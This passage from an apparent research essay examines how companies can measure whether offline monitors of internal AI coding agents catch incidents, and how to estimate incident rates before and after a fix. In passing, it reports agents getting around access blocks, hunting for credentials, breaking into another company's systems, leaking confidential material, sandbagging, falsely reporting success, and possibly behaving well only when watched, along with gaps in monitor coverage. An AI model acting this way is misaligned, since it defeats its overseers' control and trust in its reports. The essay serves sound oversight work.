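For a before-and-after comparison, the company needs enough known positives to notice if recall has changed. If recall fell from 80% to 40%, as in the first section's example, a company with 30 known positives from each period would expect the monitor to flag about 24 before and 12 after. The intervals for recall would be 61% to 92% before and 23% to 59% after, so the company would probably notice the drop. Detecting a drop from 80% to 65% would take far more known positives.

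These intervals cover only random sampling error, and past incidents also have a selection problem. The company knows about an incident only because someone or something caught it, and if that was the monitor, testing the monitor on it is circular. Anthropic says that its real transcripts were often discovered independently of the monitoring pipeline, so some may not have been. A company can deal with this by recording how it learned of each incident and testing the monitor on every incident it discovered independently of the monitor, whether or not the monitor also flagged it at the time.

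The same goes for incidents that shaped the monitor. Companies often adjust a monitor's instructions after it misses something, and the next version will do well on that case. When Anthropic widened its search for cases of internet access, it found all four known incidents again. Four out of four gives an interval of 40% to 100%, but even that is generous, because the company knew about all four before it ran the search. Finding them again was a good check that the search wasn't broken, but we can learn much less from it about how many unknown incidents the search would find.

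### Staff reports

Employees notice some incidents themselves, and a company can check whether its monitor flagged the same sessions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that high agreement means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

Suppose 300 of the company's 1,000 monthly incidents are obvious and 700 are subtle. Employees report 30, all of them obvious. The monitor flags every obvious incident and none of the subtle ones. Because it flags all 30 reported incidents, its estimated recall is 100%, with an interval of 88% to 100%, but its real recall is 30%. Collecting more reports of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

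Some evidence suggests that employees miss incidents. Anthropic's pipeline found several cases of dishonesty by Mythos Preview that nobody had otherwise detected. When an agent gets around a block and then reports success, its user has little reason to look further. Employees are also more likely to notice actions that cause them trouble, such as deleting a job, than actions that help them, such as using a short link to get a page they wanted.

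Staff reports are more useful when they describe a real incident in a session the monitor read and didn't flag, because the company then has a definite miss and can look for others like it. The company could also compare two monitors, but an estimate of missed incidents based on the incidents both flag will be too low if both miss the same things.

### Searching the unflagged transcripts

The most direct way to find missed incidents is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. This avoids most of the selection problems above, but missed incidents are rare, so a sample may contain few or none.

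In the example, 200 missed incidents are spread over 98,210 unflagged transcripts, about one in 490. Reviewers who read 500 would find one on average, and about 36% of the time they would find none. If they found none, the upper end of the exact interval would still be about 720 missed incidents, so recall could be as low as 53%. If they found one, recall could be from about 42% to 99%. They would have to read nearly 10,000 transcripts to find 20 missed incidents, which would take almost four years at the 50 a week that Anthropic's researchers manage.

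A company can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed incidents are among the 5,000 transcripts that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers who read 500 of those at random would find about 15 incidents, enough to estimate that the group contains between 85 and 245. They would still need to sample the lower-scoring transcripts separately, because incidents that the monitor doesn't recognize at all would be there.

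Some habits also leave a trace that a text search can find. The company could search every fetch call for the addresses of common link-shortening services. Say this picks out 600 sessions, reviewers judge that 400 of them involve a workaround, and the monitor had flagged 300 of the 400. That gives a recall of 75%, with an interval of about 70% to 79%, which is far narrower than seven transcripts can provide. The search finds workarounds whether or not the monitor flagged them, but only the kinds the company thought to search for. If the fix taught the agent to use some other service instead of link shorteners, the habit would seem to disappear from the search results even though the workarounds continued.

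Anthropic has done a version of these checks on the systems that monitor its training runs and score its alignment tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random, by text search, or by other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores. They didn't see many important misses. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts they read or how many misses they found, so we can't calculate recall from this result. These systems are also different from the monitors on internal coding agents.

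Reviewers reading transcripts will also miss incidents they don't recognise. Anthropic thinks its monitoring has high recall for most of the risks a coding agent poses, with the exception of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does poor work. A weak experiment or a bug looks much the same whether the agent meant it or not. If neither the monitor nor the reviewer can tell the difference, the reviewer will find no missed sandbagging in a random sample, and the company will overestimate its recall.

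### From first flag to confirmed incident

Every test so far measures whether the monitor flags an incident it reads. A company that counts confirmed incidents needs to know pipeline recall, the share of all incidents that pass every stage from sampling to a human reviewer's confirmation. Pipeline recall is the product of the pass rates at each stage. The table follows 1,000 incidents through a pipeline with illustrative rates.

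| Stage | Share that gets through | Incidents remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 0.90 | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 0.87 | 783 |
| The second-stage filter keeps it | 0.80 | 626 |
| A reviewer confirms it | 0.90 | 564 |

The pipeline loses 44% of incidents, even though no single stage looks bad. A change to any stage affects the final count. If someone tightened the second-stage filter so that it kept 60% of incidents instead of 80%, the number of confirmed incidents would fall from 564 to 423, and it would look as if a fix had removed a quarter of them.

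Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured on the incidents that reach that stage. The filter's 80% should come from incidents the monitor has already flagged, which may be more blatant and easier to judge than the average incident. If a company instead tests the filter on a general set of bad transcripts, the product may be too low. It can also be too high when the filter and monitor use different criteria, as with the two mass deletions that Anthropic's monitor flagged and its filter dropped.

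Anthropic has little evidence on the second stage. It inserted the five transcripts from its red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage of the prompt-and-completion pipeline surfaced four. The exact confidence interval for four out of five is 28% to 99%. With the other rates in the table held fixed, pipeline recall could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Anthropic didn't run a similar test on the second stage for the completion-only monitor.

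Coverage has a similar problem, since companies can be wrong about which traffic they monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring was missing all calls to sub-agents. OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coverage of those incidents was zero, so pipeline recall was also zero, however good the monitors were. Outside investigators later reviewed the agents' transcripts and estimated that about 10% of the activity was missing because some sessions had reset or ended early. Even a monitor that read every available transcript would have missed that activity.

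Testing the whole pipeline at once is safer because it requires no assumptions about how the stages interact. A company can insert known positives at the start, before sampling, and count how many a reviewer confirms at the end. If reviewers confirm 56 out of 100, the interval for the share caught is about 46% to 66%. At the rates in the table, about 63 of the 100 would reach a person. Spread over ten weeks, that is six or seven a week in a queue of 50. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they will examine those cases more closely. The company also has to remove the planted cases from its real counts and make sure they don't push real incidents out of the queue.

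A result like this holds only while the pipeline stays the same. Anthropic has changed the model behind its prompt-and-completion monitor since April, so anyone who uses the April figures to interpret autumn flags is assuming that the new monitor misses the same things.

### What companies report about recall

As far as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) knew when it wrote its research summary, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring, and neither had published enough for outsiders to judge how well it works. GovAI's main criticism of Anthropic is that it reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. This is slightly unfair to the April report, which does include the second-stage test. But that test covered only five transcripts in one of two pipelines, so it does little to answer the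 criticism, and Anthropic has published no figure for how often its reviewers recognise a real incident when they see one.

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those transcripts that reviewers then escalate.
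4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

An outsider could use the first three to estimate pipeline recall as the table does, and the fifth determines whether that estimate is meaningful. The time lag matters for measuring a fix as well as for limiting harm. If reviewers confirm half of all incidents within a week and the rest over the following month, the most recent weeks will always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. A company that checked two weeks after a fix would see fewer confirmed incidents even if the fix had done nothing.

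GovAI designed its list with sabotage in mind, so a company could follow it fully and still not know how often its monitor catches a short link. To judge a fix, the company would need the same figures for the behavior that the fix targets, and the number of test cases behind each figure.

When a company reports its own figures, outsiders also have to rely on its choice of tests. Charnock and colleagues, most at GovAI, propose giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems. The evaluators could then send agent traffic through the live pipeline to see whether the monitor reads it, check the company's catch rates, and count how many flagged transcripts the filters discard before review. METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first assessment of this kind. It examined most of what Charnock and colleagues would want to know about coverage and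 accuracy, but METR's account doesn't mention any test of escalation and review.

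## Turning flags into an estimated incident rate

Even a company that knows its monitor's recall can't calculate the incident rate from the number of flags and the recall alone, because some flags are false alarms. When incidents are rare, nearly all flags can be false alarms. Suppose agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain an incident, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the incidents and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are real incidents.

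If a fix halves the incidents to 50, the monitor flags 45 of them and about 10,000 harmless transcripts, for a total of about 10,045. That is only 0.4% fewer flags than before the fix. Chance typically moves the monthly total by about 100 flags, so nobody would notice a drop of 44. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 79 million transcripts from before the fix and as many from after. A slight change in harmless sessions could also lower the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9%. The monitor would then raise 1,000 fewer flags, more than twenty times the drop caused by the fix.

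Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), if one view in 1,000 is a violation and the labelling model has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the views it marks as violations will be false positives. Missed violations affect the estimate much less, because a labeller with 90% recall misses a tenth of the violations however rare they are, while false positives can outnumber the violations many times over.

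### Subtracting the false alarms

If the company knows the monitor's error rates, it can work backwards from the flag rate. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the two kinds of flag:

flag rate = recall × incident rate + false-positive rate × (1 − incident rate)

Moving the false-positive rate to the left-hand side gives

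flag rate − false-positive rate = (recall − false-positive rate) × incident rate

and dividing gives the correction:

incident rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, the flag rate is 1.0089%. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.0089%, and dividing by 0.89 gives 0.01%, or 100 incidents in a million. After the fix, the same steps give 50 in a million. The formula only makes sense if the monitor flags incidents more often than harmless transcripts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition for language-model judges.

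The formula works only if the company knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the true rate is 1% but the company's tests put it at 0.99%, the formula returns 212 incidents instead of 100. If the tests put it at 1.01%, the formula returns minus 12. To measure the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 3.8 million harmless transcripts, nearly four times the month's traffic. An error in recall matters far less. If the company believed the monitor's recall was 90% but it was really 80%, the formula would return 89 incidents instead of 100.

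*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and gives a formula for the chance error in the corrected estimate. This error has three sources, one for each quantity the company has to estimate. The table applies the formula to the rare incidents above and to the link-shortening company from the first section, whose monitor had 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Both columns assume that the company measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 harmless transcripts and recall on 100 known positives. The entries are standard errors, in incidents. An estimate is usually within two standard errors of the true value.

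| Source of error | 100 incidents in 1,000,000 transcripts | 1,000 incidents in 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in the month's flags | 112 | 53 |
| False-positive rate | 1,118 | 125 |
| Recall | 3 | 51 |

For the rare incidents, the corrected estimate is 100, give or take about 2,200, which is too imprecise to be useful. For the common habit, it is 1,000, give or take about 280, which is rough but enough to show whether the habit was still widespread. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the rare example, it is 99% of the measured rate, so the correction is badly needed even though it doesn't produce a usable estimate.

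The monitor's error rates also have to be measured on the agent whose incident rate is being estimated. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when someone measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. The test compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded Gemma's actual lead.

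The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The correction formula's denominator, recall minus false-positive rate, was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A coding monitor should separate good behavior from bad far better than this judge separated right from wrong answers in biology. But the agents before and after a fix are also different models, so the company needs evidence that error rates measured on one apply to the other.

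The company can avoid most of the false-positive problem by having people check flags. Suppose reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 10,089 flags and confirm nine. That implies about 91 real incidents among the flags, and dividing by 90% recall gives about 101 in total. The interval from the review sample is roughly 46 to 191, whereas the formula's estimate has a margin of plus or minus 2,200 and uses ten times as many labels. Review works better because reviewers count the actual false alarms, so the company doesn't have to predict them from a separate test.

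This review is still too small to judge the fix. If the fix halved the incident rate, reviewers repeating it afterwards would confirm four or five incidents instead of nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a halving, they would have to read about half of each month's flags, or roughly 5,000. Anthropic's researchers review 50 flags a week, so each month's sample would take them about two years.

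### Labelling a sample from every score band

Reviewing flags also requires a recall figure from another source. The company can avoid this by extending the score-based sampling described earlier from unflagged transcripts to all traffic. It divides the traffic into bands by score, has people label a random sample from each band, and multiplies the share of incidents in each sample by the number of transcripts in that band. Adding these results gives an estimate of the total number of incidents.

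The table shows how this might work for the link-shortening company, using the figures from the previous section. Of its 200 missed incidents, 150 are among the 5,000 transcripts that scored just below the threshold, and the other 50 are scattered through the rest. Reviewers label 2,000 transcripts.

| Score band | Transcripts | Labelled | Incidents found | Estimated incidents in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
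| Flagged | 1,790 | 400 | 179 | 801 |
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 600 | 18 | 150 |
| Everything else | 93,210 | 1,000 | 1 | 93 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 198 | 1,044 |

The estimated incident rate is 1.04%, and the true rate is 1%. The estimate has to be weighted because reviewers sampled the suspicious bands more heavily. Without weighting, the 198 incidents in 2,000 labelled transcripts would suggest a rate of almost 10%. The company can also estimate recall without more labelling. It is 77%, since 801 of the estimated 1,044 incidents were in the flagged band.

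The standard error of this estimate is about 85 incidents. If reviewers had labelled 2,000 transcripts chosen at random from all traffic, the standard error would have been about 220 incidents, and they would have needed nearly seven times as many labels to match the precision of the banded sample.

The estimate also stays right on average if the monitor's accuracy changes, though a worse monitor makes it noisier. If the fix halves the monitor's recall without changing the number of incidents, the missed incidents move into the lower bands, where sampling can still find them. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation of Pinterest's system, which gives riskier items a higher chance of selection and weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance. When they made the risk score much worse at separating violations from harmless content, the interval widened by 63%, but the bias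 stayed below 0.3%.

The estimate is most fragile in the bottom band, where the one incident reviewers found counts as 93 in the total. If the sample had missed it, the total would have been 951. Labelling fewer transcripts in this band would make the estimate much less precise, even though reviewers almost never find anything there. If a company labelled only 100 and moved the other 900 labels to the upper bands, the standard error would rise from 85 to about 218, which is no better than ignoring the scores altogether. The reviewers probably wouldn't realise, because about 95% of the time they would find no incidents among the 100, and the usual calculation would then report no incidents and no uncertainty for that band.

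Using automatic scores to decide which items people label can make an estimate less precise. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge's confidence to decide how many human labels to assign to each score band, for 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Compared with sampling each band in proportion to its size, this lowered the squared error for 13 of the systems, by up to about half, but raised it by 72% for one. The judge's confidence in that system's top-scoring answers was almost complete, so the method cut the labels in that band from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. In Pinterest's simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than that.

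Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling. This is probably too cautious for rare incidents, since it would put only 36 of the 2,000 labels in the flagged band and give a standard error of about 180. A company can reasonably label the upper bands much more heavily, as long as it keeps a sizeable sample at the bottom and fixes the split before anyone sees the labels. When Liu and colleagues used an early round of labels to decide how to allocate the rest, then pooled both rounds, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

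Banding isn't enough in the example with 100 incidents in a million transcripts. If reviewers read 1,000 of the roughly 990,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing, the monitor could still have missed about 3,600 incidents. For behaviour that rare, the company can estimate how many incidents its monitor catches, but it has to estimate recall from tests on known positives.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

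Having people do all the labelling is expensive at scale. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in the policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe, to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in a weekly average. A language model does most of the labelling, and people check a random subsample. A company with coding agents could use a slower, more careful model in the same way, or it could label all its agents' traffic cheaply with the monitor's own flags.

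Prediction-powered inference is a general method for combining cheap labels of this kind with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure how far the machine's average is from the human average on a small random sample, then subtract that gap from the machine's average on everything:

incident rate = flag rate on all traffic − (flag rate in the labelled sample − incident rate in the labelled sample)

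The part in brackets is called the rectifier. Suppose reviewers label a random 2,000 of the link-shortening company's 100,000 transcripts. The monitor flagged 36 of them, or 1.8%, and reviewers find 20 incidents, or 1%. The rectifier is the difference, 0.8 percentage points. The monitor flagged 1.79% of all traffic, so subtracting the rectifier gives an estimated incident rate of 0.99%. This method doesn't require knowing the monitor's recall or false-positive rate. It is also right on average, even if the monitor is badly biased, as long as the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the same traffic.

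In this case, though, the company would have done better to ignore the monitor and estimate the incident rate directly from the 20 incidents in the sample of 2,000. The monitor makes 1,190 mistakes on the month's traffic (990 false alarms and 200 misses), which is more than the 1,000 incidents, so estimating its mistakes from a sample is slightly harder than estimating the incidents themselves.

A later version of the method fixes this by giving the flags less weight:

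incident rate = incident rate in the labelled sample + weight × (flag rate on all traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.44. A flagged transcript is an incident about 45% of the time and an unflagged one about 0.2% of the time, so a sample with one flag too many probably has about 0.44 of an incident too many. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, even when the machine's predictions are biased, and a well-chosen weight reduces the noise.

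The next table compares the methods on the same 100,000 transcripts, with 2,000 human labels for each method. The weighted version assumes that the company knows the best weight.

| Method | Standard error, in incidents |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from a random sample | 300 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | 240 |
| Human labels on a random sample, monitor ignored | 220 |
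| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 180 |
| Three score bands, labelled in proportion to size | 180 |
| Three score bands, upper bands labelled more heavily | 85 |

The order of the two corrections agrees with a proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the traffic. In that situation, Rogan-Gladen discards useful information, because the labelled sample directly shows how common incidents are.

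The tie at 180 is also expected, because weighting the flags and sampling by band both stop the estimate from depending on how many suspicious transcripts happened to land in the sample. A company that does one therefore has little to gain from adding the other. Liu and colleagues found that after they split responses into ten score bands, the best possible linear correction reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%, and corrections fitted to the available labels sometimes increased it slightly. For a company that can choose which transcripts people read, score bands are simpler and, when incidents are rare, usually more precise. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the company already has a random sample of human labels and can't collect more.

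### Why a successful fix upsets the monitor's calibration

Some monitors give a probability instead of a flag. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the transcripts it scores at 70% contain an incident. With a calibrated monitor, a company could estimate the incident rate by averaging the scores over all its traffic, without any correction. But this only works while incidents stay as common as they were when someone checked the calibration.

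The table shows four groups of 1,000 transcripts that a calibrated monitor scored before a fix. The fix halves the incidents in each group and leaves the harmless transcripts unchanged. The monitor still scores each kind of transcript the same way.

| Monitor's score | Incidents before | Incidents after | Harmless, before and after | Share that are incidents after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 900 | 5% |
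| 50% | 500 | 250 | 500 | 33% |
| 70% | 700 | 350 | 300 | 54% |
| 90% | 900 | 450 | 100 | 82% |

After the fix, every score is too high because the scores were calibrated to the old incident rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transcript contains an incident depend on both how suspicious it looks and how common incidents are. A transcript that the monitor scores at 70%, just as it would have before the fix, now has a 54% chance of containing an incident.

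An average of the scores will therefore understate the improvement. In the table, incidents fall from 2,200 to 1,100. The scores of the remaining transcripts add up to 1,420, so the company would report a drop of 35% when the real drop was 50%. If a fix made incidents more common, the average would understate the increase too. To rescale the scores correctly, the company would need to know the new incident rate, which is what it is trying to estimate.

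The same thing happens with plain flags when a company reuses old labels. Before the fix, 45% of the link-shortening company's flagged transcripts and 0.2% of its unflagged ones contained incidents. The fix halves the incidents from 1,000 to 500, and the monitor then flags 1,395 transcripts. Applying the old percentages to the new traffic gives about 824 incidents, a drop of only 18%. Prediction-powered inference with the old rectifier gives 605. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates gives the correct number, 500.

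Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for Rogan-Gladen. In their simulations, the judge behaved the same way on the labelled and test data, but the share of correct answers differed. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. It uses the chance of a flag given an incident, which can stay the same when incidents become rarer. The other methods rely on quantities that change with the incident rate. Rogan-Gladen loses this advantage if the fix also changes recall or the false-positive rate. A company with only old labels should therefore use Rogan-Gladen and assume that the error rates have not changed, while one that can collect new labels after the fix should do so and use score bands.

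A successful fix can also make the monitor look worse. Precision at the company falls from 45% to 29%, and a calibration check shows that the monitor is overconfident. The monitoring team may sensibly raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, which would lower the flag rate again without any change in the agents' behavior.

### When the reviewers are wrong

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth, so their intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, dismissed correct flags on training environments. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that its monitors flagged. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could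 earn by cheating. Anthropic reported in August that the wrongly dismissed flags had left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been, but it didn't report how often reviewers made these mistakes.

If reviewers dismiss one real incident in ten, the estimated incident rate will be 10% too low. A before-and-after comparison is still valid if that share stays the same, but a fix could change it. After the link-shortening fix, reviewers see more false alarms for each real incident and may become quicker to dismiss flags. Suppose the monitor flags 800 real incidents before the fix and 400 after it, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of them before and 20% after. They will confirm 720 before and 320 after, a drop of 56% when the monitor's real catches fell by 50%. Changing the criteria for dismissing a flag can also skew the comparison. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria,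 which is a good idea, but a company that did this between two measurements would confirm more incidents in the second even if nothing else had changed.

Wrongly calling harmless transcripts incidents is a more dangerous mistake in the unflagged bands. If reviewers do this for 1% of harmless transcripts, they will report about ten false incidents in the sample of 1,000 from the bottom band, and each will count as 93 in the estimate. Even if they also miss a tenth of the real incidents, the estimate for all traffic will be about 1,890 instead of 1,000. Reviewers can therefore cause the same false-alarm problem that the start of this section described for the monitor.

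Correcting it takes little work, because a second person has only about ten transcripts to check. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar step at Pinterest, where experts check the items with the most influence on the estimate before the company accepts a sudden change as real. They report that most false positives there turn out to be borderline content, which suggests that many disagreements are about which borderline cases should count. A monitoring team would need a written rule for cases such as when an agent makes a short link and then decides not to use it.

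Wrongly dismissed incidents are harder to find because they are scattered among all the transcripts that reviewers dismissed. The company can have a second reviewer label a random share of the dismissed flags without seeing the first verdict. In the flagged band of the earlier example, reviewers who missed one incident in ten would confirm about 161 of 400 transcripts and wrongly dismiss about 18. A second reviewer who reread 100 of the 239 dismissed flags would find about seven of those mistakes, enough to show that the estimate was too low.

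## Comparing traffic before and after a fix

If a company has people label a sample from every score band both before and after a fix, it can compare the two estimated incident rates directly. A company that has only its reviewers' confirmed incidents has to allow for changes in pipeline recall, the share of incidents that pass every stage from sampling to confirmation. The number confirmed per transcript is the incident rate multiplied by pipeline recall, so dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives

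observed ratio = true incident-rate ratio × pipeline-recall ratio

Suppose agents cause 200 incidents in the month before a fix and 200 in the month after it, in the same amount of traffic, while pipeline recall falls from 90% to 45%. Reviewers confirm 180 incidents before the fix and 90 after it. Incidents seem to have halved, but the true ratio is 1, and the apparent drop comes entirely from the recall ratio of 0.5. A rise in recall can also hide a real improvement. If the fix halves incidents from 200 to 100 while a better monitor raises recall from 45% to 90%, reviewers confirm 90 incidents in both months.

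Pipeline recall can fall without any one stage getting much worse. If coverage, flagging, filtering and confirmation each lose 5% of the incidents they used to let through, recall and the confirmed count both fall by about 19%, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81.

A company that has measured recall in both periods can estimate the true ratio by dividing the observed ratio by the recall ratio. Suppose it plants 100 known positives in each period and reviewers confirm 80 each time, while the real confirmed incidents fall from 180 to 90. The estimate is 0.5, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.67. With only 20 known positives in each period, and 16 confirmed each time, the interval widens to 0.34 to 0.75. Assuming that recall stayed the same would give a narrower interval, 0.39 to 0.64, but only because it leaves out the uncertainty about recall.

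### Two flag rates that can't be compared

Anthropic published two flag rates for its internal traffic, first 0.3% and then 1%. Between the two measurements, the company switched to a new version of the monitor, and the agent, Claude Mythos Preview, also changed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company adjusted the model's training several times in response to incidents.

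Better recall can explain only a small part of the increase. Even if every flag had been a real incident, and recall had risen from 70% to 93% as it did on Minimal-LinuxBench, the flag rate would have risen only from 0.3% to 0.4%. The rest must come from false alarms, which are the most likely explanation, or from changes in the agents and their work. Anthropic marks both figures "lower is better", which makes sense only if most flags are mistakes. According to the system card, fewer than 0.01% of completions involve attempts to get around restrictions, so these attempts can account for very few of the flags.

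Someone would have to run the same monitor on both sets of transcripts to learn whether the agents' behaviour changed. In the table, only 0.3% and 1% are real figures. The other two cells each contain two invented possibilities.

| | Early traffic | Later traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier monitor | 0.3% | 0.2% or 0.5% |
| Later monitor | 1.5% or 0.6% | 1% |

The published figures are consistent with flags falling by a third on both monitors, if the missing figures were 0.2% and 1.5%. They are also consistent with flags rising by two thirds on both, if the missing figures were 0.5% and 0.6%.

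### What else changes when a company ships a fix

Even a perfect measurement of the incident rate doesn't show that the fix caused the change. Employees may give the new agent different work, for example. Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are routine edits, with incidents in 0.5% of them, and 20% involve blocked or restricted resources, with incidents in 3%. The overall rate is 1%. A fix halves both rates, but employees then give the improved agent harder work, until 60% of its tasks involve blocked or restricted resources. The overall rate is still 1%. Weighting the new rates by the old mix of tasks gives 0.5%, which shows the improvement.

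Something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw more reckless incidents in internal use than with earlier models, even though the model did better on tests of reckless behaviour. The company attributes the increase mainly to wider use and partly to slightly worse behaviour in early versions.

How far an agent goes beyond a user's request can depend more on the task than on the model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three models continue the same 100 real coding sessions in each of three scenarios. A judge scored how far each model went beyond what the user had asked for, on a scale of 1 to 10. Each model's average score differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its best and worst scenarios, while models in the same scenario differed by at most 0.43 points.

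Employees may also supervise the agent differently. If they trust the new version more, they may let it run longer and approve its requests with less thought. They will then prevent fewer workarounds and report fewer afterwards. The incident rate could go up while the count of staff-reported incidents goes down, even if the agent's tendencies stay the same.

Permissions and outages affect how often an agent has a reason to misbehave. Anthropic found that attempts to bypass restrictions were most common when the agent lacked the access its task required, or when a bug or outage stopped it from working. For example, an agent without GitHub credentials sometimes looked for some to use. If the company gives its agents a working GitHub login in the same month as the misalignment fix, many of these searches will stop whether or not the fix worked.

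New safeguards can also reduce incidents without changing the model's behavior. Mythos Preview occasionally shared confidential material with employees by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. After the monitoring pipeline found these cases, Anthropic added a classifier and controls on network traffic. A later fall in such disclosures wouldn't show that the model had become more careful. Counting blocked attempts along with successful ones helps, but an agent may retry several times when blocked, which raises the count.

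The agent may also learn more about the monitoring. Coding agents can find a monitor's code or documentation in the company's files, and a newer model may have been trained on published descriptions of it. Anthropic left details of its monitoring gaps out of the public April report partly to keep them out of future training data. If an agent behaved well only where it expected to be monitored, the incident rate would fall in the monitored traffic but perhaps not elsewhere.

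Finally, companies tend to ship fixes after a bad month. Suppose a habit causes an average of 20 incidents a month, with random variation, and the company ships a fix after a month with 30. The next month's count will on average be a third lower even if the fix does nothing.

A company can try to rule out these explanations by running one frozen monitor over transcripts from both periods, by randomly assigning tasks to the old and new agents during the same weeks, or by replaying past tasks with both agents. The table shows what each design keeps the same for the two agents.

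| Kept the same? | Frozen monitor, two periods | Random assignment | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's settings | Yes | Yes, if both use one monitor | Yes, if both use one monitor |
| Mix of tasks | No | Yes, on average | Yes |
| Users' trust and supervision | No | Mostly | No real users |
| Permissions, outages and other safeguards | No | Yes | Only if rebuilt accurately |
| Agent's beliefs about being watched or tested | No | No | No |
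| Monitor's recall | No | No | No |

The bottom row matters because a fix can change what the remaining incidents look like, or how much of its reasoning the agent writes down. The same monitor may then catch 80% of the old agent's incidents but only 40% of the new one's. The company needs known positives from both agents, whichever design it uses.

### One frozen monitor for both periods

To freeze a monitor, the company saves everything that affects its verdicts, including the exact model version, the instructions, the threshold and how much of the session it reads. The company should also freeze the filters and the reviewers' written rules. It then runs this pipeline over stored transcripts from both periods, instead of comparing new flags with old ones. Reviewers should get the transcripts in mixed order without dates, so that expecting fewer incidents after the fix doesn't affect their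 judgments.

The company can still improve its monitoring. It can use the newest monitor to protect its systems and keep the frozen one only for measurement.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, using one grading prompt for each. They ran these prompts on simulated conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave, then ran them unchanged on real conversations after its release.

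They also found that, in the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between one model and the next. In the categories with the largest swings, the change of model made more difference. OpenAI also updated system prompts and other settings during these periods, so some of the weekly variation had causes other than the traffic. Still, a company that compares one week before a fix with one week after it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the fix.

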